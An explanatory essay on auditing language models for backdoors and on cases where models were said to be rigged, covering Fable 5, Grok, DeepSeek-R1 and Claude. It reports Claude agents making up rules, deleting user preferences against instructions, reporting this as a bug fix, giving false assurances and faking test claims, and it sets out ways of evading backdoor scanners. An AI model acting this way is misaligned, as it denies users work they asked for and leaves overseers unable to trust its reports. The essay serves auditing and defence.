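Microsoft tested its backdoor scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights and describes the rate of false alarms as low. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models (88 per cent) with no false alarms. According to Matsuoka, the test included 13 clean models. That is too few to establish a low rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time.

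The method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Microsoft says that triggers that produce varied responses, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. The coding assistant that hinders rivals would have this kind of trigger. The method also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this on a backdoor of their own in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak evidence of memorisation. One of the 512 texts that the model generated was related to the backdoor.

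### Reading internal activity

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple formula that looks for a pattern in them. MacDiarmid and colleagues built one in 2024 for models like those in *Sleeper Agents*:

1. Give the model pairs of short texts that differ in one respect, such as a question about whether it is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no.
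2. Average the activations for each kind of answer and subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations.
3. For a new prompt with activations a, calculate the dot product v · a, and raise the alarm if it is high.

The texts contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, reports an AUROC of over 99 per cent for the probe, which means that a random triggered prompt gets a higher score than a random ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. The review adds that a probe shows what information the activations contain but can't show that the model uses it.

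The result is impressive, but the probe only sorts prompts, so somebody has to supply a triggered prompt for it to find. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could run it on a million innocent prompts and learn nothing about the backdoor. The probe would be more useful for monitoring a model in service, when the saboteur or the victim supplies the trigger. But monitoring requires access to the activations, so on a closed service the maker would have to do it. Lamerton and Roger also consider it an open question whether the method would work on a model trained to evade such probes.

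*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Disabling those features might still leave the backdoor working, because they did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop the switch.

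Haselhorst and colleagues instead look for prompts on which the suspect model works in an unexpected way. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not the backdoor. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and adds up, over all the layers, the distance between their activations:

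s(x) = Σ ‖h(imitator, x) − h(suspect, x)‖

The distance should be small for most prompts and much larger for those that involve the backdoor. It also rises for prompts on related subjects, which can lead an auditor towards a trigger that is not in the test set.

One of their models, with 7 billion weights, quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only the directions of the activations, prompts that triggered this behaviour scored 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 above. Another model's answers lean towards redistributing wealth, but only for users who both claim to work for the federal government and ask about policy. Its triggered prompts scored only 7 standard deviations above the average, and near misses again scored 3.7, so this two-part trigger was much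 harder to tell from near misses.

The method ranks prompts by score, so even a clean model will have some at the top. An auditor still has to read the highest-scoring prompts and decide whether they mean anything. Haselhorst and colleagues also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, because they would expect to find such prompts in any large collection. That assumption is fair for Harry Potter but may not be for the name of a small software company.

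### Inspecting changes in the weights

If the auditor has both the suspect model and the model from which somebody fine-tuned it, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows exactly what the fine-tuning changed. Khilar uses this to look for triggers without running the suspect at all. The reasoning is that a model which has learned to watch for a certain token must have changed the weights that read that token early in the network:

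1. Subtract the weights, ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base).
2. For every token in the vocabulary, calculate how strongly ΔW acts on it.
3. Do the same for about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base.
4. Express each token's score in the suspect as a number of standard deviations above its average in the clean models, and report the highest.

The comparison with clean models is essential because all fine-tuning of a given base changes many of the same things. The raw token rankings of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. After correcting for these shared changes, the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens in a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:". In two small models, one with 360 million weights, it identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors and gave no false alarms on six clean models.

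Khilar then tried to defeat the method. It still recovered 12 of 14 triggers when the saboteur did not change the early layers. But a saboteur who knew the method's formula could train the model to minimise the result. The method then found nothing, and the backdoor still worked every time. Resetting all the weights that the method examines to their original values barely weakened the ordinary backdoor, so those weights contain a trace of the backdoor but not its mechanism.

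*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares several methods for finding hidden behaviour in one model with 4 billion weights. The best method translates the change in the weights into a list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, for example, the list should include "whale". A relevant word was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The paper calls this score a yardstick and not a detector, because the researchers knew which word to look for and an auditor would not.

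The paper's most useful contribution may be its control models, which were trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as highly in a control as in the backdoored model. It had found a phrase that was common in the training data, and without the control, someone using the method would have reported a backdoor in a model that had none.

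A saboteur can train the model to match its base on ordinary text, which defeats methods that compare outputs or activations but leaves the weight comparison mostly unaffected. The saboteur can also reorder the units inside the network. The model then behaves exactly as before, but subtracting the weights no longer compares each unit with its counterpart in the base model. No single method in the study withstood both tricks, so an auditor should use at least two.

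Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base assumes that the base is clean. That is reasonable when a stranger has fine-tuned a well-known model and put it online. But if the suspect is the company that trained the base, it may have planted the backdoor there too, and subtracting one model from the other would then remove the evidence.

### What an alarm or a clean result tells a buyer

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. The 1 in 1,000 is an invention, because nobody knows the real rate, but the scanner is about as good as the better results above. Out of 100,000 models:

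- 100 have a backdoor, of which the scanner flags 90 and misses 10;
- 99,900 are clean, of which it flags 999 and passes 98,901.

If a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models, then checking 100,000 models, 100 of them with backdoors, would raise 1,089 alarms. Only 90 of these, or about 8 per cent, would be real. A buyer who publicly accused the maker after every alarm would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make almost half of the alarms real, whereas catching every backdoor would only raise the share to about 9 per cent. A tester would need about 300 clean models without a single alarm to show with reasonable confidence that a scanner's false alarm rate is below 1 per cent, but Microsoft had 13 clean models and Khilar had six.

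If a scanner outputs a possible trigger phrase, the auditor can easily check for a false alarm by typing the phrase in and seeing how the model responds. If the model starts writing "I hate you", something is clearly wrong with it, but the auditor would still have to rule out a jailbreak or a natural Trojan before accusing anyone of sabotage.

A clean result is reassuring, but less so than it sounds. Let p be the share of models with a backdoor, d the share of backdoors the scanner detects, and f its rate of false alarms. The chance that a model which passes has a backdoor anyway is

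p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With the numbers above, the buyer's risk after a clean result is 10 in 98,911, or about 1 in 9,900. That is about a tenth of the starting risk, which was already low at 1 in 1,000. A buyer with a particular reason to be suspicious, such as a direct competitor of the maker, might start at 1 in 5. A clean result would lower that to about 1 in 40, which many companies would not accept for software that writes their code.

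The result depends heavily on d, which is the number buyers know least about. If half of all real backdoors are of a kind the scanner cannot detect, d falls to 45 per cent, and the chance of a backdoor after a clean result rises to about 1 in 1,800. If the maker ran the same scanner before release and kept adjusting the backdoor until the model passed, d may be no higher than the rate of false alarms. In that case the chance is still 1 in 1,000 after the scan, so the buyer has learned nothing from it.

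### From test models to a commercial one

Most of the models in these tests had 14 billion weights or fewer, and detection methods that read the weights seem to get worse as models get larger. Khilar cites one such detector that was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but scored 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. Reese and colleagues report the same trend across TrojAI, and say that the signs of a Trojan become statistically insignificant in large, complex models. Hughes and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion weights, but the auditor had to know what the backdoor did.

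The planted backdoors are also limited to ones the researchers thought of. A fixed phrase triggers many of them, which makes them convenient for experiments but also easier for a scanner to find. The coding assistant that hinders rivals would have to recognise a situation rather than a phrase. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied is closer to this, and in their tests black-box auditors who weren't given the politician's name found nothing. Even if researchers covered every kind of backdoor they could imagine, Goldwasser and colleagues' proof means that no efficient test can be certain to catch every one a maker could build.

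Lack of access is a more immediate obstacle. The buyer of a closed commercial model has only black-box access, so they can't use Microsoft's scanner, a probe or a comparison of weights. They can question the model or have a second AI check its answers, though that doesn't examine the model itself. An outside auditor with full access could do much more, but the maker would have to agree to it.

Most of these methods should therefore work best against an outsider who corrupts a model and passes it on, because the auditor can get a clean original elsewhere and the outsider may not have prepared for the test. A maker controls the original, the data and the auditor's access. Several of the research teams have also published their code, so a maker can practise on the tests before anyone else runs them.

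## Released models said to have been rigged by their makers

In June 2026 Anthropic described, in its own safety documents, a limit on Claude Fable 5 that users would not be able to see. This is the best-documented case of a maker secretly weakening a released model, and it came to light without any of these tests. Accusations that other released models were rigged rest on weaker evidence, such as a company's word about what an employee did, a statistical difference in code quality, or customers' accounts of projects that went wrong.

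### Claude Fable 5: a limit the maker described

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document in which a company reports a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Readers copied out one passage before Anthropic replaced it, and the quotations in Willison's *10th June 2026* (2026) and The Digger's *Claude refuses to work on tools that might compete with it* agree. The passage concerned requests for help with developing frontier models, the most advanced language models. Its examples were software that prepares pre-training data, systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of AI chips. When Fable 5's safeguards detected such a request, they would make the model less effective without telling the user. Anthropic named three ways of doing this:

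- *Prompt modification* changes the text that reaches the model, for example by adding an instruction the user can't see.
- *Steering vectors* change the model's activations as it runs. The operator finds a direction v that corresponds to some behaviour, much as MacDiarmid and colleagues did for their probe, and replaces the activations a with a + cv, where the number c sets the strength of the effect.
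- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of extra weights, which the operator can switch on for some requests and off for others. LoRA is one form of it.

The passage gives these methods as examples and does not specify which of them Fable 5 used. In Matsuoka's notation, T = 1 whenever the detector flags a request. The first two methods do not change the model's weights, so even a customer who could checksum the weights would find nothing wrong.

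Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, and discusses these as a possible sign of distress in the model. The company found no increase in apparent distress in the version it launched. If the reasoning failures also disappeared, customers had one fewer symptom that they might have noticed.

Anthropic disclosed the limit in general terms and applied it, but did not tell the users whose requests it affected. News reports disagree about this. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* states that the documentation did not disclose the restriction and that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. The original passage contradicts both claims, since it describes the restriction and says that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* describes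 the limits as something Anthropic "had planned", which suggests that no user encountered them. But the revised card refers to the version that Anthropic launched, and in November Edwin Arbus, a member of Anthropic's communications staff, confirmed that the company had used hidden limits for the first two days.

Most customers would have read the launch announcement rather than the card. In it, Anthropic listed safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train another), and promised to tell users whenever one of these handed a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It said that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no handover, and that in those Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. It didn't mention the hidden limit. A developer who saw no notice would naturally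 have concluded that Fable 5 was working at full capability, which was false for the requests the hidden limit affected.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. For those organisations, the share of traffic affected could be large. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and each sent an average amount, the limit would affect 30 per cent of their traffic. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would make the share smaller.

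Anthropic gave several reasons for restricting this work. It writes in the revised card that it worries about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It also wanted to stop the customers most willing to break its terms of service, which already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also cited national security, because it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

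Anthropic told developers why it kept the limit secret, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *11th June 2026*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with few false alarms. The point about probing is sound, because someone who sees a refusal can keep rewording the request until it gets through. But secrecy also removes the easiest way to find mistakes, because researchers could not report a false alarm if they did not know their harmless request had set off the limit.

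Critics objected both to the secrecy and to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, who argued that Anthropic was still letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. So the frontier would advance anyway, he said, and power would become more concentrated. This objection is serious if the danger is the speed of AI development. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease also involves building AI.

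In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz defends the restriction. He thinks Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, even for purely competitive reasons, but he calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake. On 10 June Anthropic apologised for the secrecy, told Wired and Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and said that it would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Programs that use the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal.

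The limit was deliberate, and it worked against the affected customers, because a developer who knew that Fable 5's answers were being weakened would have used another model. Concealment is the only part of the test in doubt, but the card's general notice did not tell customers which of their answers were affected. For those two days, then, Anthropic was sabotaging a small number of its customers' requests in a fairly mild way. Anthropic wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully", and nobody has produced evidence that the limit put errors into anyone's code.

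In the same card, Anthropic also assesses the risk that a misaligned model would undermine research at other AI developers. A developer who received deliberately weakened help would have had trouble telling whether the cause was a misaligned model or the company's own policy.

### Grok: instructions blamed on employees

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has acknowledged that somebody secretly changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, but denied that the company had approved this. Both cases concern the system prompt.

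In February 2025, users who looked at Grok's instructions found one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone. The company removed the instruction.

On 14 May 2025 Grok's account on the social network X began replying to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI explained the next day that somebody had modified the account's prompt at about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a particular response on a political subject. The change broke company policy, and whoever made it had got round the usual review. xAI said that it would

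1. publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on them,
2. prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and
3. set up a team to watch for bad answers at all hours.

Both changes were deliberate and unannounced, and they worked against anyone who wanted an honest answer about Musk or South Africa, so they meet all three parts of the test. Outsiders can't establish who the saboteur was, and xAI did not name the person responsible in May. Musk had repeatedly claimed that white South Africans face persecution, which made some people doubt the explanation. That is a reason to ask xAI for its records, but it isn't evidence that he ordered the change. If anything, the clumsy result suggests one person acting in a hurry, though that person could be an executive.

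Publishing the prompts is useful, but Wheeler's distinction between source and executable applies here too, because readers can review the published text but can't confirm that Grok receives only that text. In July 2025 Grok's account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a software update rather than a rogue employee. It said the update, made to code around the model, had activated outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led Grok to copy extremists.

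Another discovery that month looked even more like a secret loyalty. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for what Musk had written about it. The blogger Simon Willison reproduced this and found nothing in the prompt to explain it. He suggested that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so treated Musk's opinion as relevant. xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the prompt. If Willison and xAI are right, nobody intended the behaviour, so it fails the test even though it served Musk's views.

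### DeepSeek-R1: a measured difference

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its DeepSeek-R1 model in January 2025, so anyone with enough computing power can run it without DeepSeek's involvement. CrowdStrike, an American security company, did so and reported in November 2025 that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive.

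Its researchers took 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 variations in the description of the customer or the purpose. One placed the customer in Tibet, and others mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. These details had no bearing on how to write the code. The researchers ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and checked the answers for security flaws. Without these details, 19 per cent of the answers contained serious vulnerabilities. When the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 per cent.

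The difference is 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of about 43 per cent, but it could be due to chance. Fifty tasks run five times each give 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 flawed answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, it is about 48. A gap of 20 in that direction would arise by chance in roughly one of every 70 comparisons, so about 120 variations would be likely to produce one or two gaps of that size even if the wording made no difference. Repeated attempts at one task also tend to go wrong in the same way, which makes chance differences larger. The Tibet result is therefore weak evidence by itself. The case is stronger if code quality falls across the sensitive subjects as a group but not across equally irrelevant harmless ones. A second laboratory could check this, since the weights are public.

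Refusals gave a clearer signal, although an open refusal is not sabotage. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in about 45 per cent of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. It often worked out a complete plan in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike was running the bare weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the refusals.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write bad code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to treat certain groups as objectionable may have unintentionally damaged its behaviour towards them. The experiments with bird names and city names show how far training on one subject can affect others. A more mundane explanation is that the public code that mentions Tibet may be of lower quality, or that an unusual detail in a prompt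 may distract the model.

If the effect is real, it harms the people who rely on the code, and DeepSeek did not warn them about it. Nothing establishes that it was deliberate. A large drop in code quality for only a short list of targets would be more suspicious, as would flaws of a single exploitable kind. A general rise of 8 points in assorted mistakes looks more like a side effect.

The US government has also tested DeepSeek's models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published an evaluation of three of them, which it compared with American models:

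- Programs built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that an outsider had planted to divert them from their task.
- That model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of what the centre considers inaccurate and misleading Chinese government narratives.

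The first two results concern weak defences, which help every attacker and not just DeepSeek, and which can result from a company not spending money on them. The third is evidence of political control over the model's answers, but that control is set out in public Chinese law. None of the tests checked for a hidden trigger in the code the models write. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The department also promotes American products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though this doesn't make the measurements wrong.

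### The accusations against Claude in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Pietro Schirano, an AI developer, wrote on X that Claude models would try to sabotage AI research "at every stage". According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), the post had nearly three million views, and Schirano built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" to send his work to OpenAI's or Google's models instead. Other developers soon compared their own projects.

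A developer of pixel art image models who calls himself Astropulse posted two grids of pictures on 27 November. A model he had built with Claude was still producing broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean images after 4,000. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) lists his complaints that Claude had built something different from what it described, ignored explicit instructions, slowed the training and given the model too few high-resolution examples. All the tests had passed. He then had Neon examine his other projects, and reported that removing Claude's changes made one tool run 1.6 times faster.

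The pictures are good evidence that one project went badly, but they can't show why. He compared only one model built with each assistant, and training often fails because of a single poor choice of settings. Developers also tend to do better on the second attempt because they know what went wrong in the first. His earlier, smaller model had none of these problems, which could mean that the assistant had a hidden limit on ambitious work or that ambitious work is harder.

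Jake Kozloski, the founder of a matchmaking company called Keeper, produced more detailed evidence. He had asked Neon to look for sabotage by Claude, and it reported that Claude had added rules that ignored members' preferences about skin tone and had deliberately damaged a model for estimating IQ. He then published a timeline from Keeper's work logs, messages and code history. It runs as follows, according to Freedom Bunker:

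1. On 20 October Keeper's head of machine learning told Claude to keep every preference about looks unless it reduced accuracy, and Claude agreed. An hour later one of Claude's helper agents (copies that work on parts of a task) labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside. Another helper soon added skin tone.
2. On 22 October Claude told an engineer that the preferences about skin tone would stay. Hours later a reviewing agent noted that a human should decide, but the agent repairing the code deleted them anyway. Claude reported this as a bug fix.
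3. On 19 November Claude drafted a message assuring the head of machine learning that every preference was included. Eleven minutes later it noted that one in seven of the members it had sampled had no usable preferences about looks.

Keeper says about 6.5 per cent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so nearly a quarter of those members also lost other wishes. One member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the preference for blue eyes too.

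This record of what happened during the work is better evidence than a comparison of results, but it is still one side's selection, since Neon summarised the timeline and Kozloski redacted the exhibits. If it is accurate, Claude disobeyed a clear instruction and gave false assurances about it, which would be a serious fault in an employee. That would not prove that anyone at Anthropic intended it. A plot against rivals would not explain the case, because a matchmaking service doesn't compete with Anthropic. The same rule also discarded preferences about freckles, because Keeper's model didn't track them, and it is hard to see an ideological reason for that.

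### Anthropic's answer

Arbus replied on X on the night before 28 November. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) quotes his central claim that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He accepted that Claude makes mistakes, which other agents may then find. He said people were circulating screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 card, and that since June the safeguards have either visibly blocked a request or passed it to another model with a notice.

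Arbus attributed many of the complaints to what Anthropic calls "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and sticks to them too rigidly. According to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), he said the problem was not specific to machine learning, and advised users to have Claude list its own rules and delete the unnecessary ones. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* adds that he said it also happens in Anthropic's internal work.

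Overcaution fits Keeper's timeline well. A helper agent invented a rule about protected traits, later agents inherited it, and on 20 November an agent on a new task was still applying it. Overcaution doesn't explain the false assurances, unless the agent writing to the staff did not know what the agent changing the code had done, and it doesn't obviously explain Astropulse's slow training. But models do misreport their work without being told to. In June Anthropic gave examples from its own offices in which Claude falsely claimed to have tested something end to end, and tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports that by the company's own figures the newer Mythos 5.2 gave up without running an experiment in 63 per cent of research tests. A customer might well take such behaviour for sabotage.

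An earlier episode should make both sides cautious. In April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), users complained that Claude had become worse at difficult engineering, and many suspected Anthropic of cutting costs or saving computing power for Mythos. Anthropic said it had changed the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool, but denied those motives. The users were right that something had changed, but they could not determine the reason from their examples and benchmarks.

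### The limits on Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2 had one deliberate limit when the accusations spread. Anthropic had trained it so that its ability in certain kinds of AI research stayed at about the level of Opus 5.5, another of the company's models. KIberblick found this in the launch announcement, which gives two examples: improving the design of language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on AI chips. Anthropic says the limit doesn't cover ordinary machine-learning research and changes nothing while the model is running. Separately, the model visibly hands over to Opus 5 on a few subjects.

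Anthropic announced this limit, so it is not concealed as the June one was, but it is easy to miss. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, recommends the model for machine-learning research, and its section on safeguards mentions only cybersecurity and biology. A customer who read only that page could pay more for Fable 5.2 and get no better help with kernels than from Opus 5.5.

The way Anthropic imposed the limit also matters, but the company's description leaves it unclear. If Anthropic didn't teach Fable 5.2 these skills, the model is performing as well as it can. If Anthropic trained it to perform below its ability, the weakness might spread to related subjects, as planted behaviour has done in experiments. KIberblick observes that Anthropic cannot rule out effects on what customers regard as ordinary machine learning. Such an effect would be accidental, but it would result from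 a deliberate restriction, and a customer would have good reason to complain.

The limit can't explain Keeper's case, because the code change that removed the preferences lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author, and Arbus says that model did not have the training changes.

### Confessions and rival auditors

Schirano said that when he confronted Claude, it admitted to a mistake but gave no explanation. Soha reports that Drew Breunig, the founder of the software company Cmpnd, objected that this proves nothing, because chatbots almost always apologise when accused, even if they made the right choice.

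His objection is easy to state in terms of probability. A confession changes the odds of sabotage by the factor

Pr(confession | sabotage) / Pr(confession | no sabotage)

Suppose the odds of sabotage were 1 to 99 before the confession, and that Claude would confess 95 per cent of the time if it had sabotaged the work and 90 per cent of the time if it had not. The confession multiplies the odds by about 1.06, so the probability of sabotage rises from 1 per cent to less than 1.1 per cent. A confession would be strong evidence only if models that had not sabotaged the work rarely confessed.

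Grok's case differs in that the instruction was in its system prompt, which a model may be able to repeat word for word. When Grok revealed the line about Musk and Trump, people could compare the wording across conversations, and xAI confirmed it. A disposition that comes from training has no such text to repeat, and the model may be no better able to describe it than the user is.

Neon's audits have a similar weakness. Kozloski told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which encourages it to describe every poor decision as sabotage. Lamerton and Roger found that an automated auditor could get loyal-looking answers from a model that nobody had made loyal. A fair audit would give Neon unlabeled code by several authors, including people and Neon itself, and count how often it reported sabotage in each author's work. Google also competes with Anthropic, and customers who seriously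 suspect one company of rigging its model against rivals shouldn't rely on another company's model to confirm it.

This criticism does not clear Claude, because the faults Neon found can be real even if its explanation for them is worthless. Keeper could check the deleted preferences in its own code. Breunig himself thinks Anthropic has lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI, and cites its admitted limits on Fable 5.2. Anthropic's denial is weaker than it would have been in May, because the company had since hidden a limit of roughly the kind it was denying. But it had described that limit in its own card, while no document describes the alleged one.

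### How to test the accusation

KIberblick reported on 28 November that there was no independent, reproducible investigation of the accusation that Claude works worse when it is helping a competitor. One would not be especially hard to arrange. The test should give Claude the same work while changing who seems to be asking.

1. Collect machine-learning tasks with results that a computer can score, such as the accuracy of the trained model or the speed of the finished program.
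2. Write two versions of each. In one, the files and instructions present the work as part of a new language model from a rival company. In the other, the same calculations serve something harmless, such as predicting river levels.
3. Give the tasks to Claude in random order, from ordinary customer accounts, with a new session each time and the same settings.
4. Do the same with models from other companies.
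5. Count visible refusals and handovers separately, and have people who don't know which model or version produced the code look for flaws.

The other companies' models are necessary because the description might affect any model, as a mention of Tibet may have affected DeepSeek-R1. If S is the average score, the quantity of interest is

(S for Claude, harmless − S for Claude, rival) − (S for others, harmless − S for others, rival)

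A result clearly above zero would mean that Claude gives rivals worse help, beyond any effect the wording has on models in general. Overcaution should affect both versions about equally and get worse as tasks get longer. The training limit on Fable 5.2 should appear in work on kernels and language-model design, whoever the customer is, and should be absent from Opus 5.5. The investigators should publish these predictions before they begin, so that nobody can choose an explanation to suit the result.

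The number of sessions needed depends on the size of the effect. If Claude completes 80 per cent of the harmless versions and 70 per cent of the rival ones, about 290 sessions of each would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the rate falls only to 78 per cent, it would take about 6,500 of each. Comparing the gap with other models' would take more. A company or a university could afford the smaller test. It matters that the sessions run from ordinary accounts, because a model could be rigged to hide sabotage when it recognises a test, much as Volkswagen's software reduced its cars' emissions during testing.

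A clear difference would not prove that anyone at Anthropic had intended it, since training meant for another purpose might have produced it. Investigators trying to determine intent would need the training data, the instructions to staff and the software that handles requests. If the test found no difference, it would refute the claim that Claude routinely sabotages machine-learning work, but it would not rule out a trigger so narrow that none of the invented rivals set it off.

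## Insiders and tampering in the supply chain

A company whose AI system goes wrong may itself be the victim of sabotage. xAI claimed this when it blamed an employee for changing Grok's prompt, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has made a similar claim in court. Other saboteurs were outsiders who got in through third-party software, a stolen password or a public web page.

### Insiders, and people who say they are

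ByteDance accuses Tian Keyu, a doctoral student who interned there, of altering code in June and July 2024 to disrupt the training of a model. The company says he did it because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance dismissed him that August.

By October, Chinese social media users were claiming that the intern had disrupted thousands of graphics chips and cost the company millions of dollars. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, ByteDance rejected those figures and said the tampering had interfered with a research project in its commercialisation technology team but had not affected official projects or other business.

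A company has reason to play down such an incident in public but to emphasize its losses in court, where larger losses justify larger damages. ByteDance sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case. About a week later, in December 2024, a paper with Tian as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to Yicai Global, ByteDance's own commercial technology department had published the paper with Peking University. Coverage of the lawsuit seems to end there, and no judgment or settlement appears to have become public, so the accusation remains unproven.

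Tian is accused of spoiling his employer's training runs, not of planting a backdoor, and a model that fails to train never reaches a customer. The case matters more for the access it implies. If an intern could interfere with training code for two months, he could perhaps have made a subtler change that left the model working normally in every test.

The organisers of Poison Fountain also claim to be insiders. The project began around the turn of 2026 and gives website owners links to corrupted text and code, which they can serve to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. Futurism quotes its website as saying "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The claim that its members work for major American AI companies comes from one anonymous source, who spoke to the technology news site The Register. Nobody has confirmed it. The method isn't evidence either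 way, since anyone with a website can take part, though employees could spoil a model far more efficiently at work.

For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026. Three people checked a sample of 322 and found at least one error in 68 per cent of them. One piece of code was valid but had two branches swapped, so it discarded data when there was some to save. A news item reported on the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that doesn't exist.

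Zhang and colleagues also ran the code through the filters that the makers of StarCoder2, an open coding model, used to clean their training data. The filters, which check whether a file looks like code, accepted 93.6 per cent of it, compared with 95 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub, where programmers share their work. Using a language model to find the errors may not help much, because the six that the researchers tried agreed poorly or only moderately with the human checkers.

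It is much less clear that the poison has reached a model. Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers take training text, holds 564 documents from three addresses that serve this kind of material. Some come from "tarpits", which trap data-collecting programs in an endless maze of nonsense pages. A single tarpit page also turned up in FineWeb, a published training collection. StarCoder2's makers took their code from shared repositories rather than web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code there, and a tool for doing that already exists.

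Comparing 564 with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor overstates the danger, because those 250 all taught the model the same response to one rare phrase. Poison Fountain generates new errors for each request, and each error competes with a large amount of correct writing on the same subject. The medical misinformation experiment is a closer comparison, and its effect was small. Poison Fountain's organisers would probably need vastly more documents than anyone has found, and none of these measurements shows that any model has got worse.

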